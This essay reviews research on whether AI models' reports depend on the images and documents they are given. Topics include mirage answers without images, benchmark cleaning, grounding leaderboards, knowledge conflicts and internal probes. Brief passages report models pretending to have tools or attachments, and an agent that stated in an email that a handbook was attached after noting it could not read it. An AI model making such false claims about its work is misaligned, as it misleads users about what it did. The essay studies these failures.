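Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with their own, in which the prompt never mentions that the image is missing. On all three benchmarks they used, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when they told it that the image was gone and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse when asked to guess in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

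The researchers suggest that models operate in two ways. When a model treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question, but when it proceeds as if it had an image, it also uses patterns that people can't easily find. A simpler explanation is that the guessing prompt was confusing. The researchers added it to instructions that still told the model to answer from the provided image, and it also asked the model to write down its reasons. They tested only one model with this prompt, and they acknowledge that their explanation is an inference. Under either explanation, designers who tell a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the image will miss some of them.

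### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Options per question | Questions removed | Expected removal if all three models guessed at random | Accuracy with images on the remaining questions |
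|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 67.1–72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3% | 48.8% | 39.1–52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0% | 48.8% | 15.4–23.2% |

The column for random guessing shows how many questions B-Clean would remove even if their wording contained no clues. With four options, three independent guesses are all wrong 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), so B-Clean would remove the other 58 per cent of questions, where at least one guess is right. Similar models probably make similar guesses, which would lower this figure. Even so, the 75.3 per cent removed from MMMU-Pro greatly overstates how many of its questions a model can answer from the text.

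Some of the clues must still be real. Without images, the three models answered 45 to 50 per cent of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing, even though the benchmark's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. The models also tended to get the same questions right. If each model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the questions, B-Clean would have removed about 85 per cent of the benchmark. The same calculation for MicroVQA gives 79 per cent, close to the actual 77, so there is little sign of shared clues there.

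The last column is evidence that models do use images. With the images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.8 per cent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, all of which it had got wrong without them. Random changes between runs would not produce such a high figure. On MicroVQA, the models did about as well as random guessing on the remaining questions, although these may be the hardest ones.

Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They also warn that a cleaned benchmark can only compare the models used to clean it. Marcus's reply, *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, treats the study as further evidence that these models don't understand what they see, and predicts that many jobs requiring visual understanding are safe until new techniques arrive. The MMMU-Pro results don't support such a broad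 conclusion.

### Why a correct report can be weak evidence

Suppose a user tries to upload the photograph of a red mug beside a laptop, and an interpreter thinks the upload is equally likely to have worked or failed. The interpreter knows from many earlier runs how often the model gives each answer with this picture and with no picture. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Answer | With the picture | Without the picture |
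|---|---|---|
| "The mug is red" | 90% | 30% |
| "There is a laptop" | 95% | 90% |

If the model answers "The mug is red", the probability that the picture arrived rises from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75 per cent. If it answers "There is a laptop", the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. Both answers are correct, but the one about the laptop is almost no evidence that the model received the picture. It can hardly be better evidence of what the model believes the picture shows, because the general expectation that mugs stand near laptops explains the answer about as well.

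Quine's linguist learns nothing from a villager who assents no matter what she shows him. Similarly, if a model says "laptop" just as often without the photograph, the laptop in the photograph is unlikely to be the typical cause that Davidson's account of belief requires.

The same answers can be used to measure input dependence. If p(r | image) is the probability of an answer r with the image and p(r | no image) is its probability without it, one standard measure of the difference is

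D = ½ ∑ |p(r | image) − p(r | no image)|,

where the sum covers all possible answers. D is 0 if removing the image makes no difference and 1 if the model never gives the same answer in both conditions. For the question about the laptop, answered yes or no, D is 0.05. Suppose that for the mug's colour the model says "red" 90 per cent of the time and "orange" 10 per cent with the picture, and "red" 30 per cent, "white" 40 per cent and "blue" 30 per cent without it. D is then 0.7. The interpreter needs repeated runs in both conditions, because a model that answers at random may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend a comparison of this kind. They report that a system for reading heart tests, which checks its components' answers against their answers without the image, reduced its mirage rate to zero.

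The published benchmark results usually allow only rough limits on how much a model's correct answers depend on the images. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 641 questions right with images and 456 without. B-Clean removed 802 questions, including all 456, and left 240. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of those 240 right with images, so about 604 of the 641 were among the questions removed. It must therefore have got at least 604 + 456 − 802, or about 258, questions right both ways, and at most 456. So of the questions GPT-5.1 got right with images, it also got between 40 and 71 per cent right without them. The mirage score of 71 per cent is the upper limit of this range.

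A model that answers correctly both with and without the picture may still use the picture when it has one and rely on expectation only when it doesn't. Similarly, someone who can say with her eyes shut where she left her mug still sees it when she looks at the desk. The matching answers are therefore little evidence that the model has a belief about the picture, but they are not evidence against it either.

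A person looking at the desk would also notice if the laptop were gone. An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on the laptop by erasing it from the picture and asking again. This test is necessary even when removing the whole image changes the answer, because the model may need the picture only to recognise its subject, as with the five-legged puma. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead looks for signs of a mirage in the model's internal activations while the image is present.

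## Experiments with documents: reports of what a text says

A document is easier to alter cleanly than a photograph. An experimenter can replace one date in a typed memo without leaving smudged edges, and a model is less likely to misread typed characters than to miscount an animal's legs. If the model learned the real date in training, the date it reports is good evidence of whether it relied on the memo or on its training.

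### A memo with the wrong date

Suppose a museum sends its staff a memo that reads, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968. We will open late to mark the anniversary." The landing was in 1969, but if a user asks what year the memo gives, "1968" is the faithful report and "1969" would be wrong.

Believing that the memo says 1968 is different from believing that the landing was in 1968. Someone who recognizes the memo's date as a misprint believes the first but not the second. We can use three questions to tell which of these beliefs, if any, a model has.

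| Question | Model distinguishes the memo from history | Model accepts the memo's year | Model reports only the year from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year does the memo give? | 1968 | 1968 | 1969 |
| What year was the landing? | 1969 | 1968 | 1969 |
| Is the memo right about the year? | No | Yes | Yes |

The correctness constraint applies to the top row, because the memo is the immediate stimulus. A model can summarise a novel with complete accuracy even if almost nothing in the summary is true of the world. The second question is harder to interpret, because a model that answers "1968" may believe the memo or may think the user wants to know what the memo says.

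### Summaries and answers checked against a text

FACTS Grounding tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as finance, medicine and law, and the models were instructed to use only those documents. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then read each response, and one unsupported claim was enough to fail it. The judges also failed evasive answers, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user had asked for the reasons.

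Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9, GPT-5 at 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1 and o3 scored 36.2. These are percentages of whole responses, so the percentage of individual claims that are faithful is probably much higher. For example, if a response makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98.5 per cent chance of being faithful, there is about a 74 per cent chance that all 20 are faithful.

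The judges also made many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The published figures imply that people rated 252 of the responses as grounded in the document and 68 as not.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it caught | Grounded responses it wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

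If the judges made errors at these rates for every model, a perfectly faithful model would score 78 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to that maximum. But a model that was never faithful would score 42 per cent, which is more than o3 scored. The error rates must therefore differ between models, unless o3 lost many points for evasive answers. It is safer to conclude that the best models of 2025 were faithful in most of their claims than to rely on the exact scores or small differences in rank.

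A grounding score doesn't measure input dependence, because a claim that appears in the document may also be in the training data. But the models that scored highest from memory didn't always score highest with documents. On a separate set of factual questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2 per cent, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 per cent from memory and 62.1 per cent with documents. The two tests used different questions, so these results are only indirect evidence that the models were using the documents.

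Vectara, a software vendor, publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, the newer version uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and Vectara's own detector scores the summaries. The articles are not public, so outsiders can't fully check the results. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges the limits of existing detectors and proposes a judge model that uses human-marked examples of hallucinations.

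A much smaller study, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), asked three commercial tools questions about a collection of documents. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. These were six of ChatGPT's 15 answers, four of Gemini's ten, and two of the 15 from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own sources. With so few answers, the difference between ChatGPT and NotebookLM could be due to chance. The errors were clustered, and Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each.

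### Documents that contradict training

To set up a conflict, researchers first find out what a model says without the document. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines the procedure for a question q and a document c′ that contradicts the model's usual answer:

1. Ask q alone and record the answer. This is the trained answer.
2. Ask q again with c′ in the input.
3. Classify the new answer as the trained answer, the document's answer or something else.

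The document can be as short as "The capital of France is London", an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026).

Early results seemed to conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept the trained answer 47 per cent of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the document 96 per cent of the time. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while Xie's used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. People would also be more likely to suspect a misprint if only one name in a passage looked wrong.

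In these studies, it may be unclear whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, addressed this by varying the instructions. They tested five open models and GPT-5.2. For each model, they first found questions it answered stably, meaning that it gave the same answer to several rewordings and rejected the alternative. They then prepared three kinds of passage for each question. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, one passage would give the same explanation, another would present a plausible case for the gravity of Mars, and the third would give an absurd cause, such as a dance party.

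When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the model's trained answer. When the models had to choose among four options using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its trained answer. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with its training. The gap would be 100 points for a model that ignored the passages and always gave its trained answer, and zero for one that followed every passage equally well. GPT-5.2 therefore depended mainly on the passage, but its training still had a considerable effect. Some of the errors may instead have occurred because a model took an option about a dance party for a trick.

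Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its trained answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 per cent when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7 per cent when the passage was plausible. Only the passage differed between these conditions, so GPT-5.2's answers depended heavily on a document it had been told to ignore. The measure D, used earlier to compare answers with and without an image, can also compare answers with two different passages. The fall from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent means that D averaged at least 0.555 between the agreeing and plausible passages.

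The plausible contradictions came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage was often a respectable source, and following it was not necessarily gullible. A person who read a credible account of the grooves on Phobos might change her mind too, and would then find it hard to answer as if she had never read it. GPT-5.2 may have gone from believing that the passage says p to believing p, or it may have failed to distinguish the two. A multiple-choice answer doesn't show which happened. The absurd passages help somewhat, because GPT-5.2 mostly kept its own answer when given them, so it was not simply repeating the latest text in its input.

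Some judge models fail to separate faithfulness from truth in the same way. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model repeated the advice when asked what the passage said about treating toothache at home. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human marker was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. Automatic scores may therefore penalise a model for accurately reporting what a false document says.

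A guess from training gives the wrong answer here, as it does with the altered animals, so a correct report is better evidence of input dependence than an ordinary summary. GPT-5.2 seems to have done far better on the passages than the models did on the animals, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### Lines deleted from a text

A reader can also be right or wrong about what a text leaves out. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing ones. The 4,302 items included poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score, called F1, counts both missed lines and false alarms:

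F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + missed).

If ten lines are removed from a poem, and a model lists eight of them as missing along with four that are still there, its F1 score is 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or 73 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average, 71.2 per cent. It did well on numbers (95.4) and poems (87.3) but badly on code (30.9), where no model scored above 40. Fu and colleagues then gave three models the opposite task of finding lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the poems and code. The models scored close to 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Scores for finding deletions were 56.9 per cent lower on average.

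Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is responsible. A model finds an inserted line by attending to its tokens, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something.

| Model | Average F1 with no marker | Average F1 with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |
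| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |

The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a person too. Inserted lines from *Harry Potter* are also easier to notice than a missing line of verse. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

The results are mixed on whether models' reports are correct. The same model could be very accurate about gaps in a number sequence and wrong about most gaps in code. The evidence that the reports depend on the input is much stronger. A model might have memorized a famous poem, but it could not have learned in training which lines an experimenter would remove at random. When it lists most of those lines correctly with few false alarms, it must have used the copy it was given.

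### Files and web pages that never arrived

A model may describe a document that nobody supplied, just as it may describe a missing image. Besides the prompts with missing attachments described earlier, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports 500 prompts for tasks that needed tools the model didn't have, including tools for reading files. Claude Mythos Preview avoided pretending to have the missing tools 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.8 per cent for the missing attachments.

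A file name may give a model enough to invent a summary of a document it never received. If the museum's memo failed to upload, but the user called it "the Apollo 11 anniversary memo", a model could write a convincing summary from its training. It would probably give the year as 1969. Because the memo gives the false date 1968, a model that answered "1968" would almost certainly have received it.

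Web pages need a check of this kind because a failed download can look like a successful one. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) lists what an automated reader may receive instead of an article, such as a block notice, a CAPTCHA, a menu or a request to accept cookies. The model's input then contains text, but not the article's text.

A model can also wrongly report that it couldn't access a page. In nine calls made with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a Google tool downloaded an entire test page but reported an error, and the model said it couldn't access the page. The model's statement matched the error report but was false according to the web server. The researchers left the tool out of their main tests because its answers did not show whether it had read a page.

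One case suggests that an AI agent can make a false claim about a file even after noticing the problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to send a welcome email to a new employee. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that it could not read the staff handbook and would not be able to attach it. It then wrote in the email that the handbook was attached. Someone who saw only the email might conclude that the agent falsely believed this. The earlier note makes it more likely that the agent was producing what welcome emails usually say.

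Often a model receives only part of a document. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) explains that some conversion software reads only the main body of a file, so the model never receives the footers or footnotes, and its summary gives no sign that they are missing. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese hospital's system that was designed to put either the whole text of an attachment or none of it into the input, so that the model would not answer as if it had read a document it had only partly seen. An experimenter should compare a report with the text that reached the model, because the conversion software, unlike an image encoder, is not part of the trained system, and its omissions are not the model's mistakes.

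### Copying and reading

A sceptic can object that none of this resembles perception. To describe a mug, a model has to turn pixels into words, but to report that the memo says 1968, it can reuse a token from the memo, much as people can copy a paragraph in a language they don't know. Sun and colleagues' copying task partly supports the objection, because contradictions that affected the models' answers had little effect on their copying. A process that ignored the sentences' meaning would give the same result, but so would a careful human copyist who understood them.

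The objection is weaker for tasks that copying alone cannot solve. When the models had to answer from the passage, the answer might not appear there word for word, so they had to choose an option that paraphrased it. They often succeeded, and their failures also suggest that they did more than copy. They did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned, whereas copying would be equally accurate whatever the passage said. What the passage said, as well as which words it contained, must therefore have affected their answers.

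Combining texts was harder. Sun and colleagues gave the models two passages that disagreed and expected them to report both answers and explain the conflict. On pairs with a plausible contradiction, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 per cent, no better than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, which scored 60.2. With an absurd contradiction, they scored 66.6 and 67.1 respectively. Copying a sentence from one passage would give only half of the required answer, so the models did more than copy, but not reliably.

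Noticing a deletion also requires more than copying, because the shortened poem doesn't list the missing lines. The model has to compare two texts to find which lines to repeat. However, Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could do the same comparison perfectly, and nobody would say that the program had beliefs about the poem. Success on this test therefore rules out plain copying but not a more complicated mechanical process.

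The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that reports about documents are only copies. A model can find the year in the museum's memo, restate it, compare it with another memo and notice when someone has deleted it, and a photocopier can do none of these. But the reply doesn't show that the models perceive anything, and it gives less support than an accurate image description would to the claim that their words are connected with things outside language. A model can do all four tasks with no contact with the Moon except through other texts. That lack of contact matters less if the belief in question is about the memo. An interpreter who wants to know whether the model believes that the memo says 1968 can ask it to do all four.

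## Measurements inside the model: whether the image shapes the report

Two models can receive the same photograph and both answer, "A red mug next to a laptop," even though only one based the laptop on the picture. Experimenters can erase the laptop and ask again, but that tests a new run with a different picture. Researchers can study the original run by examining the model's activations. This requires full access to the model, so they mostly use open models, many far smaller than commercial ones.

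### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the information that a photograph shows a laptop. She would take four steps:

1. Collect many photographs, half with a laptop and half without.
2. Run the model on each one and record the activation vector at a chosen layer.
3. Train a simple classifier on most of these vectors, with labels for which photographs contain a laptop.
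4. Test the classifier on the remaining vectors.

A common choice of classifier is logistic regression, which calculates the probability of a laptop as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the activation vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If h were only (1.5, 0.5), with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then w · h + b would be 1.5 and p would be 0.82. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers.

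If most of the laptop photographs show offices, the probe may succeed by detecting offices rather than laptops. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, probed for a spatial relation using 355 pairs of images. It kept both images of each pair in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a scene from its training.

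Even a probe that succeeds for the right reason shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which a model was right at least 93 per cent of the time while the best probe reached at most 67 per cent. Some of these concepts concerned small areas, such as a person's hair, and averaging the image vectors before probing may have diluted the information.

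### Deleting and swapping image information

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the report changes. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a method called causal tracing. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers corrupt the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer says "Paris", then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

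With the desk photograph, researchers could corrupt the vectors for the patches that show the laptop. If "laptop" became much less likely, the report depended on those vectors. If nothing changed, the model might have guessed, or neighbouring vectors might already have contained the information. Researchers can also swap activations between runs on two pictures, or steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations.

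Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a cruder method in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until nobody could make out the objects' outlines. On average, three open models kept between 29 and 48 per cent of their answers through every step. On RePOPE, a version of the POPE test for objects, they kept about half. The unchanged answers were 93.3 per cent correct, while accuracy on all the RePOPE questions fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent.

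The 93.3 per cent is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems. An answer counts as unchanged when the model gives it for both the clear and the blurred picture, so a model that examined every clear picture properly and said "no" to every blurred one would produce much the same figures.

### Mirage Probes

The original mirage experiments could not show whether a model sometimes answers as if it had no image when it does have one. For *Mirage Probes*, researchers looked for signs of this in the activations. They first ran each question with and without its image and labelled the answer given with the image by comparing the two:

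- **Mirage-like:** both runs gave the same answer in similar words.
- **Non-mirage-like:** without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it needed the image.
- **Ambiguous:** without the image, the model invented an answer that differed from the one it gave with the image. The researchers left these cases out.

"Similar words" meant a cosine similarity above 0.7. If a and b list how often each word occurs in the two answers, the similarity is

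cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Suppose a model is asked whether a scan shows pneumonia. With the scan, it writes, "The scan shows signs of pneumonia in the left lung." Without the scan, it writes the same sentence with "right" instead of "left". The similarity is 11/12, or 0.92, and both answers amount to yes, so the first answer would count as mirage-like, even though the model may have got "left" from the scan.

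To keep the probes from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times. If the five versions produced answers with both labels, the researchers kept one answer with each label as a contrastive pair, with the same image and nearly the same question.

The researchers started with three models and four benchmarks but dropped GLM-4.6-flash and the MicroVQA benchmark, which produced too few non-mirage-like answers. This left two models, Ovis2.5 (two billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion). They probed every layer of the language model, including the residual stream (the main vector that each layer updates), the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, and each attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention). They detected no sign of the label in the image encoder or the connector.

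The table gives results for the residual stream with probes trained on contrastive pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Activations with the image | Activations with the image minus those without | Words of the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
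| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The activations with the image are the most relevant, because an interpreter could use them to check a single report. They carry some information about the label, but a probe that is right 57 to 75 per cent of the time is too unreliable for judging individual answers. Accuracy reached 81 per cent with attention heads, but the researchers reported the best of many heads on the test data, which tends to inflate the result.

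The scores of 96 and 97 per cent are less impressive than they look, because the researchers recorded activations over the whole conversation, including the model's answer. If they did the same for the runs without an image, the difference would reflect whether the model had said the image was missing, which determined the label.

The last column shows how well a classifier could recover the label from the wording of the answer alone. The researchers say their contrastive probes always beat this classifier, but in their appendix, a probe of Ovis's feed-forward outputs on MedXpertQA scored 63.3 per cent, below the classifier's 66.7 per cent. That set had only 18 contrastive samples, so neither figure is reliable.

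The label is a more serious problem, because a model that gives the same answer with and without a scan may still have examined the scan when it had it. The probe may therefore detect questions the model can easily guess, whether or not it guessed this time. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may be wrong and that their evidence is only correlational. They chose this labelling scheme over two others partly because it made the probes more accurate, which doesn't show that it identifies mirages better.

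They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text of the question. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the question helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?", written Q∅:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅).

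For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the question typically made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and about a third less likely on VQA-RAD. The mirages on VQA-RAD therefore need an explanation other than helpful questions, but a false inner image is only one possibility. The researchers call the distinction a hypothesis and say testing it will require interventions.

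### The right count inside and the wrong count in the report

Labels are more reliable in studies of counting, because anyone can count the legs in a picture. Zhou and colleagues used Vo and colleagues' pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. They trained a probe at each layer of the language model to pick a count from one to nine.

In some errors, the model gave the usual number instead of the true count. A probe at some middle layer still gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8 per cent of these errors for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 62.5 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter version. The usual number became dominant in later layers.

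To test whether the count affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues swapped activations between paired pictures in the smaller model. While the model processed the normal picture, they replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the one from the altered picture, one layer at a time. They then measured the change in the natural log of the odds of the altered count relative to the usual one. Swaps in layers 4 to 10 had almost no effect. The average effect jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. The last swap replaces everything that determines the next word, so 0.301 is also the full effect of showing the model the altered picture, which raises the relative odds of the altered count by only about 35 per cent.

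The earlier swaps had little effect, but the model may still have used the count at those layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced the vector at only one position and left the normal picture's vectors in place at the others, so later attention steps could have restored the usual count.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues studied four small models using pictures of one to nine simple objects. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the count the model would give. Most types of probe had F1 scores above 80 per cent. The true count was readable earlier in the network, while the model's answer was easiest to read near the end.

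They then steered one model, InternVL2-1B, by changing its activation vector x to

x + α · RMS(x) · d,

where α sets the strength, RMS(x) adjusts for the size of x, and d points from the probe's direction for the model's wrong count towards its direction for the true one. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 per cent. Adding a random vector instead did not help.

This shows that the probe's directions can affect the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose d, so they were supplying the model with the answer. A random vector doesn't control for this, because it contains no information about the true count. A better control would push the model towards a randomly chosen wrong count. If that worked just as well, the result would show only that researchers can change the answer, not whether the model already had a correct count it could use.

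### Unreported belief or unused information

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that deep layers of the models directed more attention to the part of an image that contained the evidence, whether or not the answer was right. Vo and colleagues found the same with three-legged animals and altered logos. The title *Seeing but Not Believing* suggests that the model perceives the evidence but doesn't believe it, though one could also say that the model believes the evidence but doesn't report it.

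Neither description is necessary. Attention shows where a model drew information from, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted that information. If a person glimpses a five-legged dog for a fifth of a second, her retina receives information about all five legs. But if she says "four" and would bet on four, nobody would say she believes there was a fifth leg and failed to report it.

The correct count would function partly as a belief if it affected the model's other answers. For example, the model might say that the dog had four legs but recommend buying it five socks. Researchers would then have a reason to ask why the model hadn't reported five legs. Neither counting study looked for such effects. Where the models miscounted, the results better support the description of information that a model carries but mostly doesn't use. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) also supports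 this description. Probes identified the items in the correct solution to a visual task with scores of 0.685 to 0.729, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but predicted whether the model would answer correctly with scores of only 0.521 to 0.611.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state can meet to varying degrees. They had in mind statements such as "Paris is in France", but researchers could also apply the conditions to "This dog has five legs", said about an altered picture.

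| Condition | What it requires | Test with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "five legs" as true for five-legged dogs and false for normal ones |
| Coherence | The state fits with logically related ones and survives rewording | It also marks "more than four legs" as true and "four legs" as false |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | The method also works for chimneys and the colours of mugs |
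| Use | The model uses the state as a belief when it produces output | Reversing the state changes the reported number and the advice about socks |

The accuracy condition is similar to the correctness constraint, but it applies to internal states instead of reports. Herrmann and Levinstein connect it with Davidson's principle of charity and suggest starting with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. They ask for true beliefs rather than just reasonable ones, because truth is easier to test and better explains a model's success. A model whose reports about legs were mostly wrong could still meet this condition if its internal states were mostly right.

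However, a probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects what the model takes to be true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect this. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe for "There is a laptop" might likewise fail on "There is no laptop", which would mean it had detected something else.

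The states in the counting studies meet the accuracy condition fairly well on simple pictures, but nobody tested them for coherence. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained new probes for each model and set of pictures, so there is little evidence of uniformity. The evidence for use is weak. The smaller model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave the true count for only 6 of 197 altered pictures, and El-Shangiti and colleagues had to know the true count before they could steer a model towards it. A count also differs from a belief, because a probe that finds "five" has found a number, while the conditions concern a state that marks a statement as true. A model might represent five legs as a possible answer and then reject it.

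### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition, such as that the mug is red, with an attitude towards it, such as believing, wanting or supposing. Finding that the concepts "mug" and "red" are active inside a model doesn't establish the proposition or the attitude. The model could be representing a red mug beside a grey laptop or a grey mug beside a red laptop.

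His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would use facts about a model's computation and surroundings to list its important attitudes as they change. For the desk photograph, an entry might read "Judges, with probability 0.9, that the mug is red". The log could also include the model's goals, such as answering the user, and the reasons for each judgement.

Chalmers contrasts two versions of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour, while David Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about a person and works out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis's task is impractical with a human brain, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a language model. They still lack a complete theory of which states count as which attitudes. Chalmers notes that most theories are based on the information a state carries, how it is used, or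 both. Researchers can measure the information by probing and the use by causal tracing.

Current methods fall far short of a complete record of what a model represents. A researcher has to train a probe for each proposition she thinks of, so she won't discover a thought she didn't expect. One group made progress by training separate probes for names and countries and another to match them, which recovered facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. A similar method might match colours with objects in a photograph. Causal tracing can also be fragile. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still didn't name the tower when asked about Rome.

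### Why internal methods still need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as true for some purpose, as a lawyer treats her client as innocent in court. An accepted statement can guide what someone says, fit with other statements and apply across many subjects, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same.

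The same difficulty arises when a user shows a model a photograph of a mug and says, "Assume the mug is red." A probe may find a state for a red mug that also affects the answers, even if the model doesn't believe the mug is red. To find out whether it does, an interpreter has to withdraw the assumption, change the picture or give the model another task. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the tools and the earlier conversation in this way. They think internal methods should test hypotheses that come from observing behaviour. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they liken relying on internal methods alone to trying to discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather.

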